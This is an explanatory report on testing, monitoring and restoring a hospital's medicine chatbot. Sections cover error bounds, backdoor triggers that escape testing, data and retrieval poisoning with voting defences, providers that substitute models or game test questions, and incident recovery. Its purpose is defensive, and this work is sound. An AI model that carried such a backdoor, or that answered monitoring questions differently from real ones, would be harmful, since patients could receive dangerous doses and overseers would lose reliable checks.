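Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers to a share p of patients' questions. A randomly chosen question then has a 1 − p chance of a correct answer, and n independent questions have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all getting correct answers. The higher the error rate, the less likely a test without errors becomes. To find the bound, the hospital works out which error rate would give such a test only a 5% chance:

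(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the chatbot answers 3,000 questions without an error, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 0.1%. A chatbot with an error rate of 0.1% or more would pass this test at most about one time in 20.

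At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 100 hours to grade the test. A bound of 0.01% would take 30,000 answers and 1,000 hours. Even within the 0.1% bound, a chatbot could give about one wrong answer every two days if patients ask it 500 questions a day.

A test with a few errors still supports a bound on the error rate, though a weaker one. With one error in 3,000 answers, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and with three errors to about 0.26%. After correcting the chatbot's mistakes, the hospital has to draw new questions rather than ask the same ones again and report a perfect result.

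The bound also applies to the average over all subjects. If 2% of the test questions concern children's doses, the test includes 60 of them, and 60 correct answers support a bound of about 5%. To claim 0.1% for children's doses, the hospital would need 3,000 questions about them.

### Conditions for the bound

The test questions have to be a random sample of what patients ask. Questions written by pharmacists would probably spell the drugs' names correctly and include the patient's age, while many patients misspell the names and leave out their age. Before the launch, the hospital could draw questions from records of calls to its pharmacy. Rewording 300 questions in ten ways each would not produce 3,000 independent questions, because a chatbot that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong. In the worst case, the test is no more informative than one with 300 questions and supports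 a bound of 1%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the hospital tested 14 versions with this error rate, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passed would be about 50%. The hospital should choose a version first, then test it on questions not used to make that choice.

Graders must also recognise wrong answers. If a pharmacist notices only half of them, a test with no recorded errors supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the error rate instead of 0.1%. Automatic grading is cheaper but can be much less accurate. *Foundation metrics for evaluating effectiveness of healthcare conversations powered by generative AI* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2024) compares two sentences that both recommend regular exercise and a balanced diet for a healthy heart. BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures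 of word overlap, gave them scores of only 0.39 and 0.13 out of 1. Such measures can also give a wrong answer a high score. In a 20-word sentence about a painkiller, changing the maximum from 8 tablets to 18 leaves 19 of the 20 words the same.

The reference answers may be wrong too. If the hospital had taken its answer about loperamide from Milpharm's faulty leaflet, the grader would have marked "swallow the tablet whole" as correct. The chatbot searches the same leaflets, so it would probably have made the same mistake, and the test would have recorded no error. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, a chatbot that matched all 3,000 would give 30 wrong answers. Pharmacists should take the reference answers from a source outside the retrieval store, and recheck any reference answer that differs from the chatbot's.

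Public benchmarks can contain the same kinds of fault, and the hospital has less control over them. A public benchmark's questions may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

The bound applies only to the system the hospital tested. A new system prompt, model file or search setting can change any answer, so the hospital should store the hash of each part with the test result. A revised leaflet affects fewer questions, so staff can usually limit retesting to that medicine and its interactions. They should also test the chatbot with the same settings patients will use, because many chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently.

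### Why a backdoor escapes the bound

Suppose the hospital's model has a backdoor that produces a dangerous dose, and that its trigger phrase appears by chance in one question in a million. A test of 3,000 questions has a 99.7% chance of not including the phrase. The hospital would need about 3 million questions for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

The 0.1% bound would still be correct for the questions patients normally ask. But an attacker can change what they ask, for instance by getting them to copy a ready-made question from a web page. If one question in ten then contained the trigger phrase, about 10% of the answers would be wrong, 100 times the bound. The bound holds only if future questions come from the same source as the test questions, and someone who knows the trigger can change that at any time.

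A test can also miss false answers about a rare drug, even when no trigger is involved. If one question in 10,000 concerns the drug, a test of 3,000 questions has a 74% chance of containing none about it. Every answer about that drug could be wrong while adding only 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate. The hospital can reduce this risk by adding test questions about rare but dangerous medicines, as long as it reports those results separately from the bound.

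### Voting among models trained on separate data

A statistical test cannot rule out a backdoor, but changing how a model is trained can limit the effect of a few planted records. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each part and had the models vote. They proved how many records an attacker would have to add or remove to change the result.

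The hospital could divide its 20,000 records into 50 parts of about 400. A program would assign each record to a part using a hash of its content, so that adding one record could not move any of the others. The hospital would then fine-tune 50 models, one on each part, and ask all of them for the maximum daily number of tablets of a painkiller. If 38 models answered 8, nine answered 18 and three gave other numbers, the chatbot would answer 8.

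Adding or removing one record changes one part, and so affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from 8 to 18, which narrows the gap by two. After 14 such changes, the vote is 24 to 23 and the answer is still 8. A fifteenth could make it 23 to 24 and change the answer to 18. The number of changes that a vote can withstand is therefore half the gap between the two leading answers, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

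Editing a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, whose hash may put it in a different part. The same vote can therefore withstand only seven edits. The hospital could avoid this double counting by assigning records by permanent record number, which stays the same when the text is edited. Levine and Feizi use a similar arrangement against attacks that change only the labels on training images.

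The proof holds even if the hospital's data wasn't clean to begin with. If an attacker had already added up to 14 records, the models would have given the same answer without them. However, the training has to be repeatable, meaning the same records always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi achieved this by sorting each part and fixing the random numbers the training program used.

The protection has a price, because each model learns from less data.

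| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images that the vote withstands, for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

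Digits are easy to recognise, so a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. Photographs are harder, and splitting the set of photographs into more parts made the models so inaccurate that their votes were spread across different answers. Questions about medicines are probably more like the photographs, though the hospital's models would start with general knowledge from pretraining, which Levine and Feizi's models lacked in these tests.

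Fifty parts would not protect the hospital from every realistic attack. Even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 24 added records, and Tan and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned examples for their backdoor. To withstand 50, the hospital would need at least 101 parts, with fewer than 200 records in each, and all the models would have to agree. The proof covers only the fine-tuning records, so it does not rule out a backdoor in the base model that all the models share. If most of the models have learned the same mistake, the proof shows only that a few planted records cannot change that mistake.

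Sources appear to differ on whether voting protects against triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that it does, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. A more recent paper on generated text, by Ghitu and Wicker, lists triggered backdoors among the problems that remain open. Whether voting protects depends partly on which question the models voted on. A vote of 38 to 9 on a question that contains the trigger shows that no 14 added records could have caused that answer, but the same vote on an ordinary test question doesn't show what would happen if someone added the trigger. The hospital would therefore have to count the votes for each patient's question as it arrived.

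A less demanding way to use models trained on separate data is to compare their answers and investigate any that differ markedly from the rest, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. The comparison doesn't prove anything about a particular answer, but the hospital's pharmacists could use it to choose which 400 records to read first.

### Why free-form answers are harder to certify

Voting works well when the possible answers are few and fixed. If the models write sentences, "every six hours", "every 6 hours" and "up to four times a day" may split the vote even though the advice is the same. Voting on one word at a time creates another problem, because changing an early word changes which words are likely to come next.

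*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) deals with this by separating two guarantees. The first is that an attacker cannot change any word of the answer. The second is only that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, which is easier to prove and often more useful. The hospital might not care whether an answer began with "Take" or "You can take", as long as nobody could make the chatbot recommend 18 tablets.

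In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate model on each part, with about 1 billion weights per model. The models then voted on which software tool to use for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3 seconds, because the models had to run one after another. Running them in parallel on enough GPUs could remove the delay, but at a much higher cost.

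The guarantees for ordinary text were much weaker. The researchers split a set of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained three kinds of model on them. With the best voting method, they could prove that one poisoned example would leave roughly the first eight tokens unchanged, on average. With nine poisoned examples, that fell to about one token. Eight tokens might cover "Take one tablet every six hours", but the guarantee would not extend to a warning after it.

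Voting did better in practice than the proofs guarantee. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of trials against a single model, but in less than 6% against the vote. None of the proofs cover nearly that much poisoned data, so the result is evidence about one attack and does not rule out a better one.

The hospital could get stronger proofs if each model supplied only the maximum number of tablets and the interval between doses. The software could then insert the winning numbers into a sentence that a pharmacist had approved. This would work for questions about doses, but not for a patient who describes several symptoms and asks what to do.

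### Voting among retrieved documents

The same idea can be applied to the documents that a chatbot looks up. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RobustRAG. Ordinarily, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one malicious passage can affect how it uses the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

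For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose the search returns ten passages, one of them planted by an attacker. If six of the nine genuine passages support one choice and two support another, the planted passage's vote cannot change the winner. For short written answers, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from the answer based on each passage, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those with low counts. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up, across passages, the probabilities the model gives each possible next token. No passage can contribute more than 1 to a token's total, which limits a malicious passage's influence.

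Xiang and colleagues tested a defence against planted passages on 100 questions from each of three question-answering datasets, using two models of about 7 billion weights. They measured certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in one planted passage out of ten. Certified accuracy was 69–71% for multiple-choice questions and 26–38% for short-answer questions. Without an attack, the defended models answered 78–81% of the multiple-choice questions and 53–71% of the short-answer questions correctly. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defence as without it.

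Even when certified accuracy is low, attacks may fail on some of the remaining questions, because the proof has to allow for every possible text in the planted passage, including ones that nobody has thought of. In tests with real attacks on short answers, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time. For longer texts, the researchers used another language model to grade the results, so even the proven minimum score depended on that model's grading.

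RobustRAG needs more useful genuine passages than malicious ones, and the hospital may not have them. Its store may contain only one leaflet for a particular painkiller. If someone changes the dose in that leaflet, the other retrieved passages will be about different medicines and cannot correct it. Several passages may also come from the altered leaflet and outnumber the rest. The hospital would need leaflets from several manufacturers, or an independent medicines reference, and should give each source one vote however many passages it supplies. Checking whether two drugs are safe together would remain difficult, because the model may need to read two leaflets at once.

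Later methods improve on some of these results but rely on similar assumptions. *PRA-RAG* (2026) reports 68% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate when one fifth of the retrieved passages were poisoned, outperforming RobustRAG in the same comparison. Its proof limits how far malicious passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text, as measured by a program, which is weaker than guaranteeing a correct answer. *RAGSentinel* (2026) discards documents that are unusual according to a separate language model. Its proof holds only if most of the documents are not malicious, and the method assumes that the attacker has no access to that model.

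*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to reliable sources, and its guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. This could help a chatbot that searches the web, where an official site should count for more than a forum. The weighting would help less if someone altered an official leaflet in the hospital's own store, since that leaflet would probably have the greatest weight. For the hospital, signing the leaflets and checking their hashes takes fewer resources than any of these methods and protects the exact text that pharmacists approved.

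### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy and tampering. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk AI system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions for use must include its level of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The article sets no minimum accuracy and requires no statistical bound or proof. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

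The article also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. A company could therefore comply without certified robustness if other measures suited the risk.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rules for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

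A hospital chatbot is not automatically high-risk. One that only repeats approved leaflets may fall outside both groups, while one that recommends a dose for a particular patient is more likely to count as a medical device. A hospital in the EU should settle how its chatbot is classified before launch, because a chatbot built to give general information can easily start answering personal questions.

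### Action over advertised accuracy

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used ordinary consumer protection law to act against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, and that Workado had developed the model to classify academic writing. Accuracy on essays was a poor guide to accuracy on the blog posts and web pages that many customers wanted to check. The FTC's order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

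In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure in its advertising. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to support that rate with 95% confidence, and someone would have to check each one correctly.

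## Detecting tampering in service and restoring the system

Once patients are using the chatbot, staff need to find out quickly if someone changes it, because the earlier test results would no longer apply. They can monitor four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Tampering it reveals | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes and attestation results | Changed model files, prompts, leaflets, serving software or firmware | Up to an hour with hourly file checks; until the next restart for attestation | Changes in memory after loading; false content that staff approved |
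| Access and change logs | Edits nobody approved, logins at odd hours, a check that someone switched off | Minutes with automatic alerts; weeks if staff read the logs only after a problem | Changes made by a route that nobody logs |
| Answers to a monitoring set | Changed answers, whatever the cause | Up to a day with a daily run | Subjects without a question; hidden triggers |
| User complaints | Wrong answers that nobody thought to test for | Days or weeks | Plausible errors that patients don't recognise |

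Hashes and logs can show what changed and when, but not whether patients received bad advice. The software should send each log entry to a separate machine immediately, so that an intruder on the chatbot's servers cannot erase it. Complaints are a poor way to detect bad advice about medicines. Grok's users noticed its altered prompt because the answers were bizarre, but a patient who reads that 18 tablets a day is safe may have no reason to doubt it.

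### A monitoring set of 500 questions

A monitoring set is a list of fixed questions with known answers that a program puts to the live chatbot at intervals. Suppose the hospital's set has 500 questions, and the chatbot normally answers 480 of them correctly, or 96%. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically strays by chance, is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 500) ≈ 0.0088,

or about 0.9 percentage points. A fall to 93.5% means 12 or 13 more wrong answers and is nearly three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a score that low on fewer than one day in 100.

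If the hospital accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm on each daily run, it should set the alarm at about 94% and expect three or four false alarms a year. If the average score fell to 93.5%, the alarm would go off on only about two days in three, because daily scores would still vary around that average. Staff should therefore repeat the run after any alarm and track the weekly average. The standard error of a seven-run average is about 0.3 points, so a lasting drop of one point would stand out.

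These figures are conservative because the formula allows for chance in which questions are chosen, whereas the hospital asks the same 500 every day. The score varies only because the model answers some of them differently from one run to the next. The hospital can measure this normal variation by running the set 20 or 30 times before launch, then set the alarm accordingly.

The hospital can also remove most of the variation between the chatbot's answers to the same prompt. Answers can vary even with the random choice of words switched off, because GPUs round their sums and the result depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang have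 recently added a mode that prevents this variation, according to *LLM-42* (2026). If the hospital used such a mode for its monitoring runs, it could compare the hash of each answer with that of a recorded answer, and a single changed word would be a reason to investigate. Staff would have to record new answers after every approved update.

### Questions about high-risk facts

One altered dose changes the average by at most 0.2 points, less than a quarter of a standard error. The questions may not include the altered leaflet at all, since 500 questions, each on a different leaflet, would cover only a tenth of the hospital's 5,000 leaflets.

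The hospital therefore needs a second list of perhaps 200 questions about facts that could seriously hurt someone if the chatbot got them wrong, such as children's doses and the maximum doses of common painkillers. Each question has one correct number, so a program can extract the number from the chatbot's answer and check it. A single wrong answer should raise an alarm, whatever the average score.

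If the chatbot gets each of these questions right 99.9% of the time, at least one answer will be wrong by chance on about 18% of days. The program can ask a failed question again and raise the alarm only if the second answer is also wrong. If such failures are independent, this reduces false alarms to about one every 14 years. An altered leaflet would produce the wrong dose nearly every time, so asking again would seldom hide the tampering. The program could also check the rest of the store by asking questions on another 170 leaflets each night, which would cover all 5,000 in a month.

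The test questions should reach the chatbot through the public website, as patients' questions do, and the list of them should be kept on a machine that the chatbot's administrators cannot access. Otherwise, an intruder could make the chatbot answer only the test questions correctly.

### Finding the cause of a change

A chatbot's answers might get worse for reasons other than tampering. One is data drift, since patients' questions and medical advice change. The provider of a rented model may also have updated it without notice, or the serving software may have a fault.

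The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest looking at the speed of the change, because a gradual decline is more likely to be drift and an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a useful first guess, but drift can also be sudden. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a change of units in incoming data. If the hospital's website began sending children's weights in pounds instead of kilograms, the doses could go wrong at once without any attacker. An attack can also be gradual, if the attacker makes many small changes over several months.

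A monitoring set cannot detect changes in what patients ask, because its questions stay the same. Staff should compare the topics of recent questions with those in the original test. For example, a new medicine might account for 5% of patients' questions but not appear in the test. The set can also raise false alarms. If a manufacturer lowers a maximum dose and the hospital approves the new leaflet, the chatbot's correct new answer will fail until someone updates the reference answer.

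A reference copy helps with the other causes. This is a separate machine with the approved model, prompt and leaflets. Staff can ask it and the live chatbot the same questions.

| Cause | Hashes and change log | Live chatbot's score | Reference copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with stored files | A mismatch or an unapproved change | Falls suddenly, or one fact changes | Normal |
| Tampering in memory | No mismatch | Falls suddenly, or one fact changes | Normal |
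| Serving fault | No mismatch, but often a recent approved update | Falls, perhaps on one server only | Normal |
| Silent update to a rented model | The deployer's own files match | Moves suddenly, up or down | Normal, if the weights are public and the deployer has a copy |
| Data drift | No mismatch | Steady while complaints rise, or falls after an approved leaflet revision | Same as the live chatbot |

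Tampering in memory and a serving fault can look identical in these checks, so staff should treat the problem as tampering until they find another explanation.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how confusing an accidental fault can be. On 5 August 2025, the company's systems began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could discard the most likely next token.

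Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware, so the reports did not point to one cause.

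The hospital's monitoring set would probably also have missed the first fault in its early weeks. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, about four of the set's 500 questions would have been affected, and even four extra errors are less than one standard error. With 16% going to the wrong servers, about 80 questions would have been affected, and the alarm would probably have gone off if a fifth of those answers had become wrong. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. The hospital should run its set on each of its two servers separately, since a fault or an intruder may affect only one.

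### Checking what a rented service runs

A hospital that rented its model would have no weights to hash, so it would need other evidence that the provider was running the advertised model.

Asking a model to identify itself is not enough to detect tampering. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could often name their family but could not reliably give their size or tell whether they had been compressed. A system prompt could usually make them claim to be a different model. The team also trained programs to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but these did no better than guessing.

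Cruder substitutions are easier to notice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (addresses where a service offers a particular model), 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers, although a failure does not prove that the reseller swapped the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's official service but only about 37% through the resellers. A hospital would be unwise to use such a service anyway, but a monitoring set would reveal a drop of that size on its first run.

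Cheap methods can also detect whether a service has changed since the last check. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts for which a model's next token varies between two options even at its least random setting. A tiny change to the model can make one of those tokens stop appearing. Their method sends five such prompts to the service three times each. On nine models that the team had altered slightly, its AUROC was 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

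The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Customers who missed the notice would have had no other warning.

If a service returns the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, a prompt consisting of the letter "x" is enough to check the service for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to check 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They detected about 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 benchmark questions. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace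 return the probabilities.

These methods compare a service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, so they cannot show that it was running the right model to begin with. They also do not show whether a change matters to patients, so an alarm is a reason to run the monitoring set immediately.

To check a provider's claim directly, the hospital needs its own copy of the advertised model, which it can get only if the weights are public. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a copy to measure how unlikely each of the service's answers is. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the method adjusts for that and then counts the answers that are still extremely unlikely.

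With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. In simulations where a service secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the method caught the substitution in at least 69% of audits for 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. But the method almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model, when its developer served it and the answers were long. It caught this substitution in at most 7% of audits, even when the older release supplied a quarter of the answers.

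Recomputation is a stricter check, in which the hospital feeds the question and the service's answer into its own copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each point. Both sides must use the same seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, or switch the randomness off. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the service had not been tampered with. They could detect compression to four bits per weight almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output, or about 225 words. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models tested, differences between untampered set-ups were large enough to hide the smallest changes.

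Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. The hospital can make this harder by recomputing a random sample of patients' conversations, chosen after the provider has answered them. If the provider cooperates, attestation gives stronger evidence than any test of the answers.

### Restoring the service

When the nightly questions show that a painkiller's maximum has changed from 8 tablets to 18, the hospital should take these steps:

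1. Stop or restrict the service. The website shows the pharmacy's telephone number instead of the chatbot. Blocking questions about that painkiller alone is reasonable only if staff are sure that nothing else has changed. They should cut off patients' access but leave the servers running, to keep what is in memory.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the memory, disks and logs to a machine that the chatbot's accounts cannot reach, and record a hash of each copy.
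3. Find the last verified version of each part. The dates may differ. The model file may be sound while last night's backup of the leaflets already contains the altered dose.
4. Restore. Staff first fix the flaw and replace any passwords or keys the intruder could have used, or the same change may reappear the next day. They then install the verified versions on a clean machine.
5. Retest. The restored chatbot has to pass the monitoring set, the high-risk questions and some new questions about the painkiller before patients can use it again.
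6. Identify affected users. The search covers the time from the last check that the altered part passed until the service stopped. At 500 questions a day, a daily check leaves about 500 conversations to examine. An error that comes to light through a complaint three weeks later leaves about 10,500. The logged hashes show which of these used the altered passage.
7. Notify them. Patients who may have taken a dangerous dose come first, preferably by telephone and with the correct dose. The hospital should then tell their doctors, any regulator that the law requires it to inform, and the supplier if the altered part came from one.

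A patient may take the next dose within hours, so a second group of staff should start the last two steps as soon as they have copies of the logs. The hospital can go back to an earlier version before it has proved the cause. Anthropic, for example, could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

The first notice of an incident can be brief. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place. It also promised a technical account, which followed five days later.

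### When the model needs retraining

If someone altered the system prompt, a leaflet, the serving software or the finished model file, the hospital can fix the problem by restoring a clean copy. If the model learned from altered records, restoring the records is not enough because this does not change the model's weights.

If the hospital has kept a fine-tuned model from before the false records arrived, it can go back to that model while it prepares a replacement. Otherwise, it has to correct the data and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model. Training the poisoned model further on good records is unreliable because backdoors often survive it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones during training, but note that this cannot repair a model already trained. If the fault is in the base model, the hospital should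 choose a different base model.

Drift may also call for retraining, and the agencies advise operators to update their models regularly with current data. When a dose changes, the hospital can usually just approve the new leaflet, because the chatbot takes the dose from there. If the chatbot still gives the old dose when supplied with the new leaflet, the hospital should correct the training records and fine-tune the model again.

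## How these security measures are assessed

An outside assessor, such as a regulator, an insurer or another hospital that wants to use the same chatbot, may have to judge whether the hospital's chatbot is well protected. The assessor usually has only a few days and works mainly from what the hospital and its suppliers provide. This evidence can range from a sentence in a brochure to a digital signature that the assessor can verify on their own computer.

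### Five kinds of evidence

One claim an assessor might check is that nobody can change a leaflet without a second pharmacist's approval. The table lists the evidence they might receive for it, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | The hospital writes on a form that two people approve every change | The writer may be mistaken, or may not have checked |
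| Written policy | A dated procedure requires a second approval | Staff may ignore it |
| Operating record | A log names the author and approver of each of last year's 300 revisions | Someone may have changed a leaflet by a route that nobody logs |
| Attack test | Testers with one pharmacist's login try to change a dose and fail | Testers with more time or different access might succeed |
| Checkable proof | The assessor recomputes each leaflet's hash and verifies both pharmacists' signatures | Both pharmacists may have approved a false dose, or someone may have stolen their keys |

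This order applies only when all the evidence concerns the same claim. A valid signature is excellent evidence that a leaflet has not changed since its approval, but not that the dose is right. An assessor should therefore write down the exact claim before grading the evidence. Some claims cannot be proved with current methods, such as the claim that a large model has no backdoor. The best evidence an assessor can expect for that claim is a test with known error rates.

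Checking operating records as well as policies is important. An assessor who had read only xAI's policy on prompt changes would have had no reason to worry about Grok, but records of the unauthorised change in February 2025 might have raised concerns.

Assessors often check only a sample of records, which can miss gaps just as a sample of training data can miss poisoned records. If 15 of the hospital's 300 leaflet revisions had no second approver, an assessor who checked 25 at random would have about a 26% chance of missing them all. The hospital's log is machine-readable, so the assessor can check all 300.

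How much an attack test reveals depends on its conditions, so the assessor should ask what the testers were allowed to attack, what access they started with, how long they had and whether staff noticed them. For example, a test of McKinsey's Lilli that excluded the database would have missed the risk to the system prompts that CodeWall reported. The assessor should also ask for the list of flaws the testers found and evidence that someone tested the repairs.

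### What chatbot evaluations ask about security

Most of the questions in published methods for evaluating healthcare chatbots are about topics other than security. Hua, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, searched the medical literature for evaluation frameworks and found 11. They merged these into one list of 271 questions, the Health Care AI Chatbot Evaluation Framework (HAICEF).

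Of HAICEF's 271 questions, 108 concern design and operation, such as how easy the chatbot is to use, and 107 concern trustworthiness and usefulness. The other 56 cover safety, security, resilience, privacy and fairness, so only some of them can be about tampering. HAICEF defines security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and divides it into three topics: methods of protection, security standards and the reliability of third parties. The definitions refer to data and systems in general and do not mention model files, system prompts or retrieval stores.

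The framework covers data provenance under safety and monitoring under reliability, but both are also relevant to tampering. An assessor could use these headings to ask for the hospital's source log and monitoring results.

The list may have so little detail on security because the team's searches required words for health, chatbots and evaluation frameworks. General guidance on securing AI systems would not normally match all three. Hua and colleagues also did not formally grade the quality of the frameworks they found, and they say that HAICEF still needs testing in real settings.

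HAICEF does not assign scores to its questions and has no pass mark. The team intended it to prompt discussion, and expected a patient and a developer to weigh the same answers differently. They arranged it as a pyramid with safety, privacy and fairness at the base, and suggest that there is probably little point in continuing if a chatbot fails at that level. If a supplier claims to "meet HAICEF", an assessor would therefore still need to know which questions it answered and what evidence supports each answer. For example, one question is whether the chatbot complies with data privacy regulations, and a supplier could answer "yes" based on a lawyer's opinion or a year of access logs.

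CAPE, a shorter framework for therapy chatbots, does give scores. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) describe it in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*. It has 34 items in eight sections. Reviewers answer most items yes or no, and each section gets an average score between 0 and 1. The sections cover matters such as rapport with the user, response to a crisis, privacy and accessibility, but none is devoted to security.

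The researchers tried CAPE on four popular chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can publish versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. In June 2024, two reviewers each talked to every chatbot twice, playing a different fictional patient with depression in each conversation. All four chatbots scored 0 for information about their training data and knowledge base, because the reviewers could not identify the sources. This is the study's most useful result for assessing tampering, because outsiders cannot check where the data came from without a list of sources.

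A high CAPE score is weak evidence against tampering, because the few conversations reviewers have with a chatbot would probably not trigger a backdoor. The score also applies only to the version they tested. The chatbot's builder could rewrite its instructions the next day without changing the published score.

Averaging is a particular problem for security because an intruder needs only one way in. In a section with four items, a chatbot that fails one still scores 0.75. That score may fairly summarize how well a chatbot builds rapport, but it would be a poor summary of the hospital's security if the failed item were an unprotected retrieval store.

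The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI, treats security unevenly across its publications. According to Hua and colleagues, its 2023 blueprint for trustworthy AI lists security and resilience among seven requirements. But CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for chatbots that give general health advice groups its recommended tests under usefulness, fairness, safety and reliability, and transparency. A hospital could run tests under all four headings without anyone trying to alter the chatbot.

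These frameworks are still useful for their intended purposes. The hospital could use HAICEF to check that it has not overlooked a whole subject, such as accessibility, and assess tampering separately.

### Questions to put to suppliers

Government guidance on AI supply chains is a better source of questions about tampering. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published its guide in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guide covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, while the joint guidance of May 2025 concentrates on data.

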